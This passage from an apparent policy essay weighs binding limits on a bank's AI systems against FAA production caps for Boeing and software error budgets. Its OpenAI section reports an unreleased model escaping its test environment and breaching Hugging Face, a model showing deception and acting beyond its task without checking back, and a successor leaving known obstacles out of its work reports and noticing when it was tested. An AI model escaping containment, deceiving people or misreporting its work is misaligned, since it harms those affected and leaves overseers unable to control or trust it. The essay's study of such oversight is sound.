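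The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month on October 17, 2025, more than 20 months after it began the closer oversight (American Machinist's *FAA Approves 737 MAX Rate Increase*, 2025). FAA inspectors first reviewed the production lines themselves (Yamat and Funk, 2025), so the decision rested on more than the indicators. In May 2026, after another successful FAA review, Ortberg said production should reach 47 a month within a couple of months (Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says*, 2026).

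The cap probably held back less production than its duration suggests. Boeing did not reach 38 aircraft a month until the second quarter of 2025, so for much of the time before that, its own problems limited output more than the FAA did. Of these cases, the six indicators are the closest to what the example bank needs, because Boeing knew in advance what it had to achieve and could see each month how far it still had to go.

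### Error budgets in software

Software companies routinely use a version of the same idea. Google popularised the "error budget", the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. If a company promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed, its budget is the other 0.1%, or 100,000 failures for a service that receives 100 million requests in four weeks.

Under Google's model policy, a team that uses up its budget halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service again meets its target over the previous four weeks. The freeze might last a few days or several weeks, depending on when the failures occurred. Developers therefore have a reason to make each release reliable, since a bad one leaves less budget for the next. They can also take more risks while they have budget left.

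A bank could set an error budget for its chatbot by allowing ten faulty replies to reach customers each quarter. In the earlier test, about 15 got through, so the team would add no new functions until the rate fell. Error budgets work well for websites because a computer can count failed requests within seconds, but a bank may take months to learn that a loan model has refused the wrong people. Until then, those errors don't count against the budget. Worse detection therefore makes the limit looser, so a bank should use an error budget only for faults it finds quickly.

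### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved network isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the changes to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

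On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in October, and researchers had raised concerns during internal testing (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that safety chief Saachi Jain described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The reasons given identify specific behaviours, but outsiders can't tell from them how far the model fell short.

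Seven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). It performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests have become less reliable and the challenge is growing.

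That argument is persuasive about the tests, but it doesn't show that shelving GPT-6.1 was pointless. OpenAI kept a model that failed its own standard away from customers, and it acted before release, whereas the Fed and the FAA acted after people had been harmed or endangered. OpenAI would now go further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

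### The dispute over binding limits

The most obvious objection to binding limits is their cost. Boeing needed higher output to improve its cash flow while it carried $53 billion of debt, according to Air Data News' *FAA Approves Boeing to Raise 737 MAX Output After Safety Reviews*. Controls cost money even when they cause no delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs.

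Delaying a model can also harm customers. Suppose a new fraud model would stop 300 more frauds a month than the old one. If it waits three months for a validator, customers lose money to 900 frauds that the bank could have prevented. None of the five measures in the bank's report would show this harm. The bank should therefore estimate the harm from each delay and move such a model to the front of the queue, or launch it early with restrictions.

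Limits may also lead staff to use AI without oversight. If the bank postpones 29 systems and ten of the teams use personal chatbot accounts instead, those ten uses get no checks, while reported utilisation falls to 100% as planned. After the Hugging Face breach, people with urgent work also looked for a way around a limit, though that limit was on what a model would do rather than on launches. The company tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence, but they refused because the requests looked like hacking, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model, according to Fortune (2026).

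Supporters of binding limits can point to how easily companies drop voluntary ones. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic says that its commitment to safe scaling hasn't changed and that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI to pause. Both companies have slowed some releases, but neither is stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Banks are not obviously stricter, since few of ProSight's respondents said their institutions would pause a model after a severe finding.

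A bank that sets its own limits faces the same temptation. In the fourth quarter, its managers can either postpone 29 projects or raise the stopping level to 130%, and raising the level is much easier. Without any limit, though, the bank ends the year with 3,665 hours of overdue checks and keeps adding systems faster than it can check them.

The case for binding limits is strongest for high-materiality systems, where one fault can harm thousands of people before anyone finds it. For a tool that summarises meetings, the delay would probably do more harm than the faults it prevented. A regulator could therefore require each bank to set stopping levels for its high-materiality systems, much as UK banks already choose their own impact tolerances. The bank would report every time it crossed a level, changed one or granted an exception. Reporting would make it harder for banks to raise the levels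 quietly, though it wouldn't guarantee that the levels were sensible.

The bank can limit displacement by offering approved tools for low-risk tasks during a stop. It should also search for unregistered systems a month or two after each stop begins, starting with the teams whose projects it postponed.
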